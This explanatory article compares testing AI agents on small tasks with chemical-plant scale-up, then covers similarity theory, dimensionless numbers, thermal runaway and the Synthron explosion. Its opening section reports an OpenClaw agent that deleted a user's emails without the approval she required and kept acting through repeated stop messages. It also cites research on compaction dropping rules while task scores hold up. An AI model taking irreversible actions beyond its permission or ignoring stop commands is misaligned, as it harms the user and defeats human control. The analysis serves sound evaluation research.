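# Why agent behaviour validated on small tasks breaks when task size grows

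## What happens when an agent tested on a small task is given a large one?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool such as an email program, and reading the result. Before using an agent for something important, people usually try it on a small task and assume it will behave the same way on a large one. They are often right, but when they are wrong, the cause may be something that had no effect in the small task. Chemical engineers know this problem well because they have to predict how large plants will behave from tests in small vessels.

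### The inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an agent had started deleting her email against her instructions. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Yue ran on a Mac mini at home. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website offers to clear the user's inbox.

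Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue's workflow had run without trouble on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then pointed the agent at her real inbox. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduced the request in a weblog post the same day.

Yue's screenshot of the chat shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 in the evening. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands throughout, including one, labelled a "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety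 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of messages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, describes only an attempt to delete.

Yue said that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction during the compaction. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the agent's earlier actions and, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains, every other piece of data the agent handles, which in this case meant the emails. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, runs the loop, supplies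 the tools and manages what the model sees. OpenClaw is a scaffold with a language model inside it.

When the history nears the limit of the window, the scaffold has to make room. In compaction, it usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the window. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it unless a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a file that the scaffold reloads.

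A hypothetical example shows how weeks of trial could have missed this. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the scaffold compacts at 90%, and an average email takes 500 tokens. The agent can then read at most 360 emails before the first compaction. A test inbox of fifty emails takes up only 25,000 tokens, so if each session starts afresh, the owner could repeat the test a thousand times without triggering a compaction. Those runs would not show what happens to the instruction when the scaffold compacts the context.

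Yue's diagnosis is plausible, but it is a user's diagnosis of a single event, and she did not rule out another cause. When someone on X suggested that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop. Readers cited by Tom's Hardware say that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot consists of that word alone, so the scaffold may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later gave the central mechanism independent support by reproducing unapproved deletions after compaction in a laboratory version of the task.

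### Three ways for a task to be larger

Yue's real inbox held more mail than her toy one, but a task can also grow while the amount of mail stays the same. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy forty short emails by marking each one "keep" or "delete".

*Input size* is the amount of material the task makes the agent read, in tokens or in items. If the forty short notes were replaced with forty long threads with attachments, the agent might have to read 400,000 tokens instead of 4,000. It would still have forty separate decisions to make, and the owner would allow it the same time and money.

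*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) defines *horizon* as the number of dependent steps an agent must execute correctly to succeed. It makes sense to count the steps of an efficient run, so that an agent's detours do not make the task itself longer. In the earlier example of forty short notes, suppose the agent now has to find an unpaid invoice, look up the matching order, write to the supplier about a discrepancy, read the answer and file the corrected invoice under the order number. The agent has hardly more to read, but a wrong order number near the start makes the later steps wrong too. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over a workflow of twenty. If every step has to succeed and the errors are independent, the chance of completing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

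*Resource limits* are the caps on the agent's tokens, money, running time, tool calls and helper agents. If the forty notes and the original chore stay the same, but the agent gets all night and twenty helpers instead of ten minutes and none, it can check its work more thoroughly. It can also do more damage before its owner wakes up. However, an agent may not use the extra resources. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each had to balance their own use of tokens, outside computing power and time. Both left more than half of their API budget (the money for calls to the model) unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

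In ordinary use these quantities rise together. A fuller mailbox means more reading and often more steps, and owners tend to allow more time for bigger jobs. When a big job goes wrong, it is hard to tell which increase was responsible. Benchmarks have the same problem. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, complain that realistic benchmarks often change the complexity of the situation, the length of the interaction and the design of the interface at once. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares short, medium and long tasks, but the groups also differ in subject and difficulty, so it reports associations rather than a causal effect of length. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of simulated business work, sorts tasks into five bands from 64,000 to 1 million tokens and bases each task's tool-call limit on a reference solution.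 Without this adjustment the agent would run out of calls on the long tasks, but it also means that the limit changes with the workload.

Separating the effect of many steps from the effect of a long context requires an experiment designed to do so. Mittal used synthetic exercises, such as keeping track of account balances, though these look little like office work. The ordinary version was compared with two others. In one, the agent received the same number of operations over the same number of turns, but with a shortened history. In the other, it received all the operations in a single turn.

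A fixed limit can also cause trouble when the load on it grows. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) works through an invented company whose AI system handles 300 cases a day in a trial. One case in a hundred involves an unsafe attempt, each attempt that slips through costs $200, and the company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe attempts among them. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss with no review at all is $219,000, so the trial passes however well the reviewers perform. The company then proposes handling 1,644 cases a day. Staff can now review just over a third of the cases, and they stop about 31% of the unsafe attempts, while the company needs to stop about 75%. With these numbers, expected losses exceed the company's limit above roughly 921 cases a day, but a trial at 300 would not reveal that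 threshold unless someone did the calculation.

### Success and conduct

Success is whether an agent completes the task, and conduct is whether it follows the user's rules while doing so. An agent can do the task well and still break the rules. Yue's agent cleaned her mailbox energetically but did not wait for permission. Wang and colleagues call an instruction like hers a side constraint, meaning a requirement about how the work may proceed that stays in force until the user changes it or its scope ends. Removing a side constraint leaves the goal unchanged but makes actions that were forbidden acceptable.

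Checking whether an agent completed its task does not show whether it followed a rule such as "ask me first". If Yue would have approved every deletion the agent made, the mailbox would have ended up in the same state whether or not the agent asked her. *SkillHorizon* scores its tasks by checking the final state of the environment, which is a sensible way to measure success. To check whether the agent followed such a rule, a grader also needs a record of what the agent did and when.

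Salle and colleagues have the best evidence so far that, as a run gets longer, an agent's summaries can lose the rules it was given while its task scores hold up. They kept one scaffold fixed, gave agents long jobs such as rebuilding a program from its documentation, and forced compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Compacting earlier means compacting more often, which creates more chances to lose information. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks and, less clearly, on another. The program-building task had three rules: the agent could not copy the original, could not use the internet, and had to write its own implementation. On average, the first summary already lacked about one of these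 rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing.

Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent's progress is saved in files on disk, which it can reread after a compaction, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. They found the same imbalance in recordings of real users working with coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

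These results call for caution because an agent may follow a rule even when the summary omits it. The figures for the three rules also come from only two programs, with two runs for each setting, and another language model did the judging. But an evaluator who looked only at the scores of the two large-window models would have concluded that compaction was harmless and had no reason to look for the missing rules.

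### The engineers' version of the problem

Engineers call the move from a small trial to a larger operating size scale-up. O'Reilly's *Introduction* to the scaling of chemical processes says this problem gave chemical engineering its main impetus to become a profession in the first two decades of the twentieth century. The core theory of scale-up, similarity theory, sets out what has to stay equal between a small system and a large one, but practice is less orderly. *Advanced Manufacturing Progress* (2024), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes scale-up as risky and prone to unexpected results. It adds that universities usually do not teach scale-up, so engineers keep rediscovering the same lessons at great expense. Attride's *Rude Awakenings in Pilot Plant Operation* reports a case from Eastman Chemical in which a batch distillation, meant only to separate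 liquids by boiling, unexpectedly became a reactive distillation, in which the chemicals also react with each other. As in Yue's account, the larger run brought out a process that the small one had not shown.

Nobody seems to have applied chemical scale-up theory to the evaluation of language-model agents. The closest published work borrows from neighbouring subjects:

- Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, use the engineers' own method, dimensional analysis, on simulated swarms of drones. They combine numbers of drones, weapon ranges and rates of fire into quantities without units, and the results of many simulated battles then fall on one curve, with a sharp break between winning and losing. Their "agents" are moving bodies that follow programmed rules, with no language model involved.
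- Song and Cai take the idea of a phase transition from physics, as a working vocabulary and not as a claim about thermodynamics. In one of their puzzles Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at the smallest setting for how much it had to keep track of, and never once that setting was four times as large.
- *Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives* (2025) argues for working out how the cost of an agent system grows with the size of the problem. Its subject is time, energy and money, and it leaves conduct aside.

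The comparison between chemical plants and agents is therefore untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. The same physical laws hold in a flask and in a ten-thousand-litre tank, and engineers often know which quantities in those laws matter. There are no equivalent equations for agents, and a developer can change the compaction trigger or replace the model overnight. The comparison will be useful in practice only if someone finds quantities that evaluators can measure in a small test and use to predict where behaviour will change in a large one.

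## When does a small test predict what a large process will do?

A small test predicts a large process when the two are similar in the strict sense engineers use. *Similarity theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, calls two physical phenomena similar if a simple conversion turns the measurements of one into those of the other, as a fixed factor turns inches into centimetres. A large tank may take ten times as long to mix as a small one and still be similar to it, provided that an engineer can work out that factor beforehand.

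Engineers use ratios to convert the result of a small test into a prediction for a large system. If a tank is 30 centimetres wide and holds liquid 30 centimetres deep, the ratio of depth to width is 1, whether someone measures in centimetres or feet. A ratio whose units cancel like this is a dimensionless number, and engineers can compare it across systems of different sizes. A dimensionless number that must be equal in the small and large systems for one to predict the other is a similarity criterion.

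### Kinds of similarity

The simplest requirement is that the small and large systems have the same shape. Two tanks have *geometric similarity* if every length in one, including the width of the stirrer and the depth of the liquid, is the same multiple of the corresponding length in the other. Levin (2005), in *How to Scale Up Scientifically*, an introduction for drug manufacturers, writes that a lack of geometric similarity is often the main obstacle to applying the theory. Even machines from one product line can have different proportions, as do the Gral 10, 75 and 300, three sizes of a mixer for wet powders.

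Two tanks have *kinematic similarity* if their flow patterns also match, with velocities at corresponding points in one fixed ratio. They have *dynamic similarity* if the forces at corresponding points are in a fixed ratio as well. The main forces in a stirred liquid are inertia, which keeps moving liquid moving, and viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. If two tanks have the same shape and the same ratio of inertial to viscous forces, the flow pattern is the same in both.

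*Thermal similarity* extends the idea to differences in temperature. *Scale-up* (Zlokarnik, 2005), a standard German textbook, uses the roasting time of a joint of meat as an early example. The small and large joints must have the same Fourier number, αt/L², where t is time, L is thickness and α measures how fast heat spreads through the meat. A joint of the same shape that is twice as thick therefore needs four times as long at the same oven temperature.

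*Chemical similarity* means the concentrations at corresponding points match, so the reaction has gone equally far. This is hard to achieve because the reaction does not slow down in a bigger vessel. If half the starting material reacts within 100 seconds in a well-mixed flask, half will also react within 100 seconds in a well-mixed tank at the same temperature.

### The pi theorem

The pi theorem gives the number of ratios that an engineer has to consider. Suppose n variables describe a process, and their units involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time. The engineer can then rewrite any physical relation among the variables as a relation among n − k independent dimensionless numbers. The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, who popularised it in the United States, although Levin notes that others had proved it earlier.

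Take a stirrer turning in a tank of liquid, where the designer wants to know how much power the stirrer will draw. If the tanks all have one shape, and have baffles (strips on the wall that stop the liquid from spinning round as a single mass), five variables are enough:

- power, P, with dimensions mass × length² / time³
- density, ρ, with dimensions mass / length³
- viscosity, μ, with dimensions mass / (length × time)
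- stirring speed, N, in revolutions per second, with dimensions 1 / time
- stirrer diameter, D, with the dimension length

Five variables in three dimensions leave two dimensionless numbers. To find one that contains the power, the designer cancels the dimensions in turn. Dividing P by ρ removes mass and leaves length⁵/time³. Dividing by N³ removes time and leaves length⁵, and dividing by D⁵ leaves a pure number, the power number:

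Po = P / (ρN³D⁵)

The same steps work for viscosity. Dividing μ by ρ leaves length²/time, dividing by N leaves length², and dividing by D² leaves a pure number. Engineers turn this one upside down and call it the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity:

Re = ρND² / μ

The problem is now Po = f(Re), where f is a curve that depends on the shape of the stirrer and the tank. The theorem does not give the curve, so someone still has to measure it, but that now takes far fewer runs. Testing every combination of ten values each of density, viscosity, speed and diameter would take 10,000 runs. Ten runs at well-spaced Reynolds numbers would trace the same curve.

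Cleaver's *Rules of Thumb* describes the general shape of the curve for stirrers. Below a Reynolds number of about 10, the liquid moves in smooth layers and the power number is inversely proportional to the Reynolds number. Above about 10,000, the flow is turbulent and the power number is constant. An engineer who measures a power number of 5 in a small turbulent tank can therefore calculate the power for a large turbulent tank of the same shape without another test. But an engineer who measured only smooth flow and extended the trend to a turbulent tank would typically predict a power number hundreds of times too low. The trend fails because a different mechanism now governs the outcome, a shift called a regime change.

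Levin points out that this procedure, dimensional analysis, works even when nobody knows the equations that govern a process, which makes it worth considering for agents. But Karanfil and Ravani (2025) note in *Scaling Digital Twin Models* that the theorem allows many sets of dimensionless numbers for the same system and doesn't show which numbers matter most.

### The Damköhler number

The Reynolds number leaves chemistry out. Gerhard Damköhler, a German chemist, published a ratio that brings it in while he was a young assistant in Göttingen in the 1930s. The Damköhler number is the rate of reaction divided by the rate of transport, where transport means whatever brings the chemicals together, such as stirring or diffusion. Because a fast process takes a short time, engineers can also write it as a ratio of times:

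Da = reaction rate / transport rate = transport time / reaction time

*An interview with Gerhard Damköhler on the Damköhler number* (Marchisio, 2024), an invented conversation with the dead chemist, explains the two extremes of this number. When it is close to zero, the chemicals mix thoroughly before much of them has reacted, so the speed of the reaction limits the process. When it is very large, they react almost as soon as they meet, and the limit is how fast they mix. A process can move from one extreme towards the other as the tank grows, even if the recipe stays the same.

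Engineers measure a tank's mixing time by injecting a detectable liquid and timing how long its concentration takes to settle. Cleaver's rule of thumb is that mixing does not slow a batch reaction if the reaction's half-life is at least eight times the mixing time.

### Making a tank a thousand times larger

Suppose a laboratory tank is 30 centimetres wide and holds water 30 centimetres deep, which is about 21 litres. Its stirrer is 10 centimetres across, turns five times a second and has a power number of 5. The Reynolds number is 50,000, so the flow is turbulent. A company wants a production tank of the same shape with 1,000 times the volume, so every length grows tenfold and the stirrer becomes a metre across. The company must decide how fast the larger stirrer should turn.

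The answer depends on what the company wants to keep the same, and four quantities are candidates:

- *Power per volume* sets the intensity of the fine-scale turbulence. In turbulent flow, power goes as N³D⁵ and volume as D³, so power per volume goes as N³D².
- *Tip speed*, the speed of the ends of the blades, goes as ND. It matters for materials that a fast blade would damage.
- *Reynolds number* goes as ND² if the liquid is the same.
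- *Mixing time* goes as 1/N. Cleaver's rule is that a turbulent tank is 99% mixed once its whole volume has passed through the stirrer five times. The stirrer pumps a volume proportional to ND³ each second, and the tank's volume is proportional to D³, so the diameter cancels. For a standard six-blade turbine in a tank of these proportions, the mixing time multiplied by N is about 39, which gives 7.8 seconds in the laboratory.

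To hold power per volume fixed, N³D² must stay the same while D grows tenfold. The new speed is therefore 10^(−2/3), or 0.215, times the old one, so the stirrer turns 4.6 times slower. The other rows of the table come from similar calculations.

| Held fixed | Stirring speed | Mixing time | Tip speed | Power per volume | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per volume | ÷ 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 2.2 | same | × 22 |
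| Tip speed | ÷ 10 | × 10 | same | ÷ 10 | × 10 |
| Mixing time | same | same | × 10 | × 100 | × 100 |
| Reynolds number | ÷ 100 | × 100 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10,000 | same |

No row keeps everything the same, and two are plainly impractical. If the mixing time is fixed, the metre-wide stirrer must turn five times a second and draws about 625 kilowatts, compared with 6 kilowatts if power per volume is fixed instead. If the Reynolds number is fixed, the stirrer turns three times a minute and delivers less than a watt to 21 tonnes of water, which takes 13 minutes to mix.

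The liquid in that last tank follows the same flow pattern as in the laboratory tank, but a hundred times more slowly, as the theory predicts. The chemistry does not slow down with it. A reaction with a half-life of 100 seconds easily meets Cleaver's condition in the laboratory, where eight mixing times come to 62 seconds. With the Reynolds number fixed, the condition would require a half-life of almost two hours in the larger tank. Even the sensible choice of equal power per volume gives a mixing time of 36 seconds, which would require a half-life of 290 seconds. The production result will therefore depend partly on the stirring, even though the laboratory result depended on the chemistry.

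Riekert (1983), in *Maßstabsvergrößerung chemischer Reaktionsapparate*, credits Damköhler with showing in 1936 that a chemical reactor cannot be scaled up with full similarity. If a stirred tank is made ten times larger in each dimension, keeping the Reynolds number equal requires the stirrer to turn 100 times more slowly, but keeping the Damköhler number equal for the same reaction requires it to turn at the original speed. A liquid 100 times as viscous would satisfy both conditions, but it would be a different product. Heat also becomes harder to remove, because the tank's surface grows only 100 times while its volume grows 1,000 times, and if heat builds up, the reaction may run away.

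Calculation can only partly make up for the limits of a small test. Riekert explains that engineers have to use their model of the reactor twice, first to infer the reaction rates from laboratory behaviour, and then to predict the full-scale reactor from those rates. Flows of heat and material at the edges of a reactor can affect the reaction inside it in ways that engineers cannot learn from theory or the small experiment. Computers have improved greatly since Riekert wrote, but engineers still need rates from a real experiment.

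### Partial similarity

Engineers therefore settle for partial similarity. They identify the mechanism that governs the outcome they care about and keep its dimensionless number the same at both scales. Then they check whether the other numbers have changed enough to affect that outcome. Zlokarnik, who spent his career in process research at Bayer, writes that partial similarity is often the best engineers can achieve with difficult mixtures such as foams and slurries.

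Ship models are the classic case. A moving hull loses energy to friction with the water, which depends on the Reynolds number, and to the waves it makes, which depend on the Froude number, a ratio of inertia to gravity. In *Modeling and Similarity*, Wassgren considers a model at one hundredth of full size. The model has to move at a tenth of the ship's speed to match the Froude number, but at a hundred times the ship's speed to match the Reynolds number in water. Matching both at once would require a liquid with a thousandth of water's viscosity, and no common liquid comes close.

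Naval engineers match the Froude number and deal with friction separately. They measure the total drag on the model, calculate the part due to friction and subtract it. They scale up the remainder, which is the wave drag, then add the calculated friction on the real ship. For a 1:80 model of the US Navy frigate *Oliver Hazard Perry*, the result came within about 5% of the measured drag. The procedure works because engineers can calculate hull friction well enough without a model.

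Aircraft designers can often ignore a mismatch in Reynolds number between a model and the full-size aircraft. Juniper, in *Fluid Mechanics*, describes a wind-tunnel test in which matching both the Reynolds number and the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) would require an expensive pressurised tunnel. Experience has shown that the Reynolds number has little influence above roughly a million, so the engineers match only the Mach number and keep the Reynolds number above the range where it would affect the results.

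Cleaver reports that the most common choice for stirred tanks is to hold power per volume constant, though this does not suit every process. Power per volume has units, as tip speed does, so the practice seems to contradict the theory. Chemical Processing's *Mixer Scale-Up Demands Constant Attention* (2013) warns that holding a dimensionless group constant often leads to incorrect or impractical mixers.

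Some parts of a process do not grow with the tank, which resolves the apparent contradiction. The size of the smallest eddies in a turbulent liquid depends on the liquid and the power per mass. In the example above, these eddies average about 0.04 millimetres across in both the laboratory and production tanks, as long as power per volume is equal. Cells are also the same size in both tanks, so equal power per volume preserves the ratio of eddy size to cell size, which is a dimensionless number.

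A process for growing engineered immune cells followed this route. *Scalable CAR-T production in a 2-litre perfusion stirred-tank bioreactor with automated harvesting* reports scaling it from 250 millilitres to 2 litres at equal power per volume. The two vessels were not geometrically similar because their stirrers had different designs. The developers also calculated the Reynolds number, the tip speed and the size of the smallest eddies.

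The other half of the method is checking the quantities that change with scale. *Design space definition for a stirred single-use bioreactor family* covers tanks from 50 to 2,000 litres. At a given tip speed, the power per volume fell as the tanks grew, as expected from the table above, but measurements showed that every size could still mix its contents in under 30 seconds. A much larger increase in size is riskier. *Upscale fermenter design for lactic acid production from cheese whey permeate* takes a design from 3 litres to 300,000 litres at constant power per volume. By the proportionalities above, the largest tank would need about 13 times as long to mix as the smallest.

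The tank a factory has available is rarely the right shape. Chemical Processing's *Don't Get Mixed Up By Scale-Up* (2005) works through a move from a 5-gallon pilot tank to a 3,000-gallon production tank, with the tip speed held constant. A tank of the available width with the pilot's proportions would hold only 1,948 gallons, so the engineer fills it deeper. This cuts the torque per volume, a measure of mixing intensity, to 80% of its pilot value, and adding a third turbine to the shaft restores it. The engineer catches the drop by changing one thing at a time and recalculating all the mixing variables after each change.

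Karanfil and Ravani wanted to predict the forces on a wheel loader's bucket from data on a loader of another size. Their nine variables reduced to six dimensionless numbers, few of which would be equal across existing machines. They trained a neural network on simulations of a 3.3-tonne and a 26-tonne loader to estimate a correction for the mismatch, and its estimates accounted for 99% of the variation in that correction. The result is useful, but it depended on data from more than one size, which a single small test does not provide.

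### One missing variable

All of this assumes that the engineer has listed every variable that affects the outcome. Levin calls this list the relevance list and insists that it must be complete. Equal numbers guarantee similar behaviour only if they come from the full list.

Omitting one variable can lead to a bad design. Suppose the designer of the example tank wants to predict the reaction's yield and lists density, viscosity, stirring speed and stirrer diameter, but forgets the half-life. Yield is already dimensionless. The four listed variables involve three dimensions, so they leave one dimensionless number, the Reynolds number, and the designer concludes that yield depends on it alone. The mathematics is correct, but it gives a production stirring speed of three turns a minute, the slowest-mixing design in the table. Including the half-life would have produced a second number, the stirring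 speed multiplied by the half-life, which is another form of the Damköhler number.

More tests in the laboratory tank at normal speed would not have exposed the mistake. The liquid there mixes well within the half-life, so doubling the stirring speed barely changes the yield and stirring seems irrelevant. For the same reason, a test inbox of fifty emails does not reveal compaction. One remedy in Cleaver's scale-up checklist is to detune the small equipment until it reproduces conditions in the large equipment. Slowing the laboratory stirrer from 300 to 65 revolutions a minute would give the tank the 36-second mixing time that the production tank has at equal power per volume. The Reynolds number would still be just above 10,000, so the turbulent formulas would apply, and any loss of yield would appear in a 21-litre test instead of a 21,000-litre one.

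A variable can also matter in a small system but have little effect in a large one. Wassgren's example is surface tension, the force that pulls water into drops, which has a stronger effect at smaller scales. Someone who scales up results from a tiny apparatus without accounting for surface tension will overestimate its effect in the larger system.

Drug makers have met this problem in wet granulation, where a mixer combines powder with a liquid binder to form grains for tablets. Levin describes a theory by Hans Leuenberger and colleagues that used eight variables, which gave five dimensionless numbers, but left out viscosity. Their experiments showed that the amount of liquid needed grows in proportion to the batch. This rule held across different sizes and makes of mixer, but only for binders that were not viscous. Another group replaced two of the variables with viscosity and tested mixers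 of 25, 100 and 600 litres. After corrections for differences in shape, one curve covered all three sizes, but the correlation was only 0.79, and Levin notes that many outliers remained unexplained. The scatter may mean that the list of variables was still incomplete, although errors in measuring power could also have contributed.

### *E. coli* in a 12,000-litre tank

Biologists grow the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in tanks to make proteins and other products. They usually feed it glucose slowly, because cells that receive too much at once turn part of it into waste products such as acetate. In a bench-top vessel, the stirrer spreads each addition almost at once, so all the cells are exposed to roughly the same concentration. Most large tanks have a single feed inlet, and the glucose takes longer to spread from there through the liquid.

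Bylund, Collet and Enfors (1998), in *Substrate gradient formation in the large-scale bioreactor lowers cell yield*, grew bacteria to about 30 grams per litre in a stirred 12,000-litre tank and measured glucose near the top, middle and bottom. The concentration fell with distance from the feed point, and reached up to 400 times the average when the feed entered a relatively stagnant zone. The cells produced acetate, and the yield of cell mass was up to 20% lower than at bench scale.

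The Damköhler number explains this. The transport time is how long the stirrers take to distribute the glucose, and the reaction time is how long the cells take to consume it. A larger tank increases the transport time but not the reaction time. Oxygen supply adds to the problem. *Thinking big in small scale* points out that industrial tanks usually receive their feed at the top and their air at the bottom. The cells with the most glucose may therefore have the least oxygen to burn it.

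*Physiological responses to mixing in large scale bioreactors* tested this explanation in a 22-cubic-metre tank and in a scale-down model, a small system that reproduces the conditions of a large one. The model had a zone of high glucose to imitate the area around the feed. Formate, another waste product, built up in the large tank, which suggested that some pockets had too little oxygen. When the researchers created similar conditions in the small reactor, the cells switched on several stress genes, and the response eased when they returned to the zone where glucose was scarce. The researchers attributed part of the lost yield to cells repeatedly making acetate and taking it up again.

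The tank's 12,000-litre volume was only part of the cause of the problems with *E. coli*. Bylund and colleagues observed 400 times and 20% as extremes, and the unevenness depended on how well the liquid mixed at the feed point. Losoi (2022), in *Substantial gradient mitigation in simulated large scale bioreactors*, found that better placement of several feed points restored the yield of simulated large tanks to that of an ideally mixed one, by shortening the distance between the glucose and the cells without changing the tanks' size.

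The size of the effect also depended on what the experimenters measured. The yield of cells fell and acetate appeared, but the bacteria made their product at nearly the same rate in the plant as on the bench. A company that tracked only that rate would have concluded that the scale-up had succeeded.

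## Why did chemical processes that worked in small vessels fail in large ones?

In the 12,000-litre tank of *E. coli*, poor mixing lowered the yield. Scaling up can do far more damage when the reaction gives off heat. Heat is produced throughout the liquid but leaves only through cooled surfaces, usually the walls, and a larger tank has less wall area per litre.

Heat also makes reactions faster. Heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly, according to the Joint Research Centre's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a European Commission review of 90 accidents. If a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 degrees Celsius, then warming the liquid from 10 to 40 degrees above the temperature of the cooling water makes the reaction produce eight times as much heat, but the walls remove only four times as much. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the walls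 remove it, the liquid gets hotter and the reaction speeds up further. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and the resulting pressure may burst the vessel.

### The Semenov number

In a well-cooled tank, the reaction warms the liquid until heat leaves as fast as the reaction produces it, and the temperature settles. If the liquid then warms by a degree, it loses heat faster than the reaction produces it and cools back down. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* shows that heat production and removal also balance at a second, higher temperature. This balance is unstable. If the liquid gets any hotter, the reaction produces heat faster than the tank removes it, and the temperature runs away. With less cooling surface per litre, the two balance temperatures move closer together until they meet and disappear. The temperature then runs away even without a disturbance.

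The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, recounted how he put this into mathematics in the late 1920s. He borrowed the idea from his work on electrical insulators, which can fail in a similar way: a current heats the insulator, and the heat lets more current through. The resulting ratio is now called the Semenov number. Campbell (2015), in *The effect of external heat transfer on thermal explosion*, gives it as:

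ψ = k₀c₀ⁿqE / (hSᵥRT₀²)

Here k₀c₀ⁿq is the heat that each litre produces per second at the temperature of the surroundings, T₀. The walls' ability to pass heat is h, and Sᵥ is the surface per unit of volume. RT₀²/E is the temperature rise that makes the reaction e (about 2.72) times faster. The Semenov number therefore compares the heat the reaction produces at T₀ with the heat the walls would remove after a rise of that size.

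Let θ be the liquid's temperature rise, measured in units of RT₀²/E. Heat production is then proportional to ψe^θ and heat removal to θ, so the temperature can settle only if ψ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, at θ = 1. If the Semenov number ψ is above this critical value, no temperature balances heat production and removal.

The Semenov number has surface area per unit of volume in its denominator, so it grows in proportion to the vessel's length if everything else stays the same. Suppose a reaction whose rate doubles with every 10-degree rise in temperature has a Semenov number of 0.02 in a 1-litre vessel. The table shows what happens in larger vessels of the same shape.

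| Vessel | Length compared with the 1-litre vessel | Semenov number | Where the temperature settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 °C above the coolant |
| 100 gallons | 7 | 0.14 | 2.5 °C above |
| 1,000 gallons | 16 | 0.31 | 7.6 °C above |
| 2,450 gallons | 21 | 0.42 | nowhere: the reaction runs away |

The threshold for losing control of this process is about 1,640 gallons. A company could test the process at 1,000 gallons, see the liquid settle less than 8 degrees above the coolant's temperature, and still lose control at 2,450 gallons.

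These numbers are invented, except that the largest vessel is the size of the reactor at T2 Laboratories, whose explosion is described below. The calculation assumes that the reaction does not use up its ingredients and that larger vessels have no extra cooling coils. As Campbell notes, Semenov assumed perfect mixing. Semenov's colleague David Frank-Kamenetskii studied the opposite case, in which heat escapes by conduction through still material. The equivalent number then grows with the square of the vessel's length, so the same enlargement would multiply it by about 440 instead of 21.

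Measurements from real equipment also show that large vessels lose less heat per kilogram. Etchells's *Why Reactions Run Away*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts per kilogram for each degree of difference from its surroundings, while a reactor of 2.5 cubic metres typically loses about 0.5. If a reaction produces a steady 5 watts per kilogram, glassware that loses 5 watts per kilogram per degree will hold it one degree above room temperature. The large reactor would let it rise by 10 degrees, even before the extra warmth speeds the reaction up. A reaction that has to be heated in the laboratory may therefore have to be cooled in a factory.

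### Synthron's larger batch

On 31 January 2006, a runaway reaction led to an explosion that killed one worker, injured 14 people and destroyed the Synthron factory in Morganton, North Carolina. Synthron made paint additives by linking small molecules, called monomers, into long chains, a reaction that gives off heat. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), a customer had ordered 12% more of one additive than a standard batch would produce. Instead of running two half-size batches, the plant superintendent enlarged the recipe to make the whole order at once in the same 1,500-gallon reactor.

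The reactor got rid of heat by boiling. Vapour rose into a water-cooled condenser above the vessel, turned back into liquid and drained down again. The process was therefore safe only while the condenser could condense all the vapour.

The recipe called for operators to load part of the monomer, add an initiator to start the reaction, and then feed in the rest slowly to limit how much could react at once. The superintendent put almost all of the extra monomer into the first load. Copelli, Torretta and colleagues (2014), in *Runaway Reactions and Vapor Cloud Explosions*, put the standard first load at about a quarter of the total, which explains how 12% more monomer overall became 45% more at the start. Gyenes and Carson, in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, confirm that the 45% refers to the monomer present when the reaction began.

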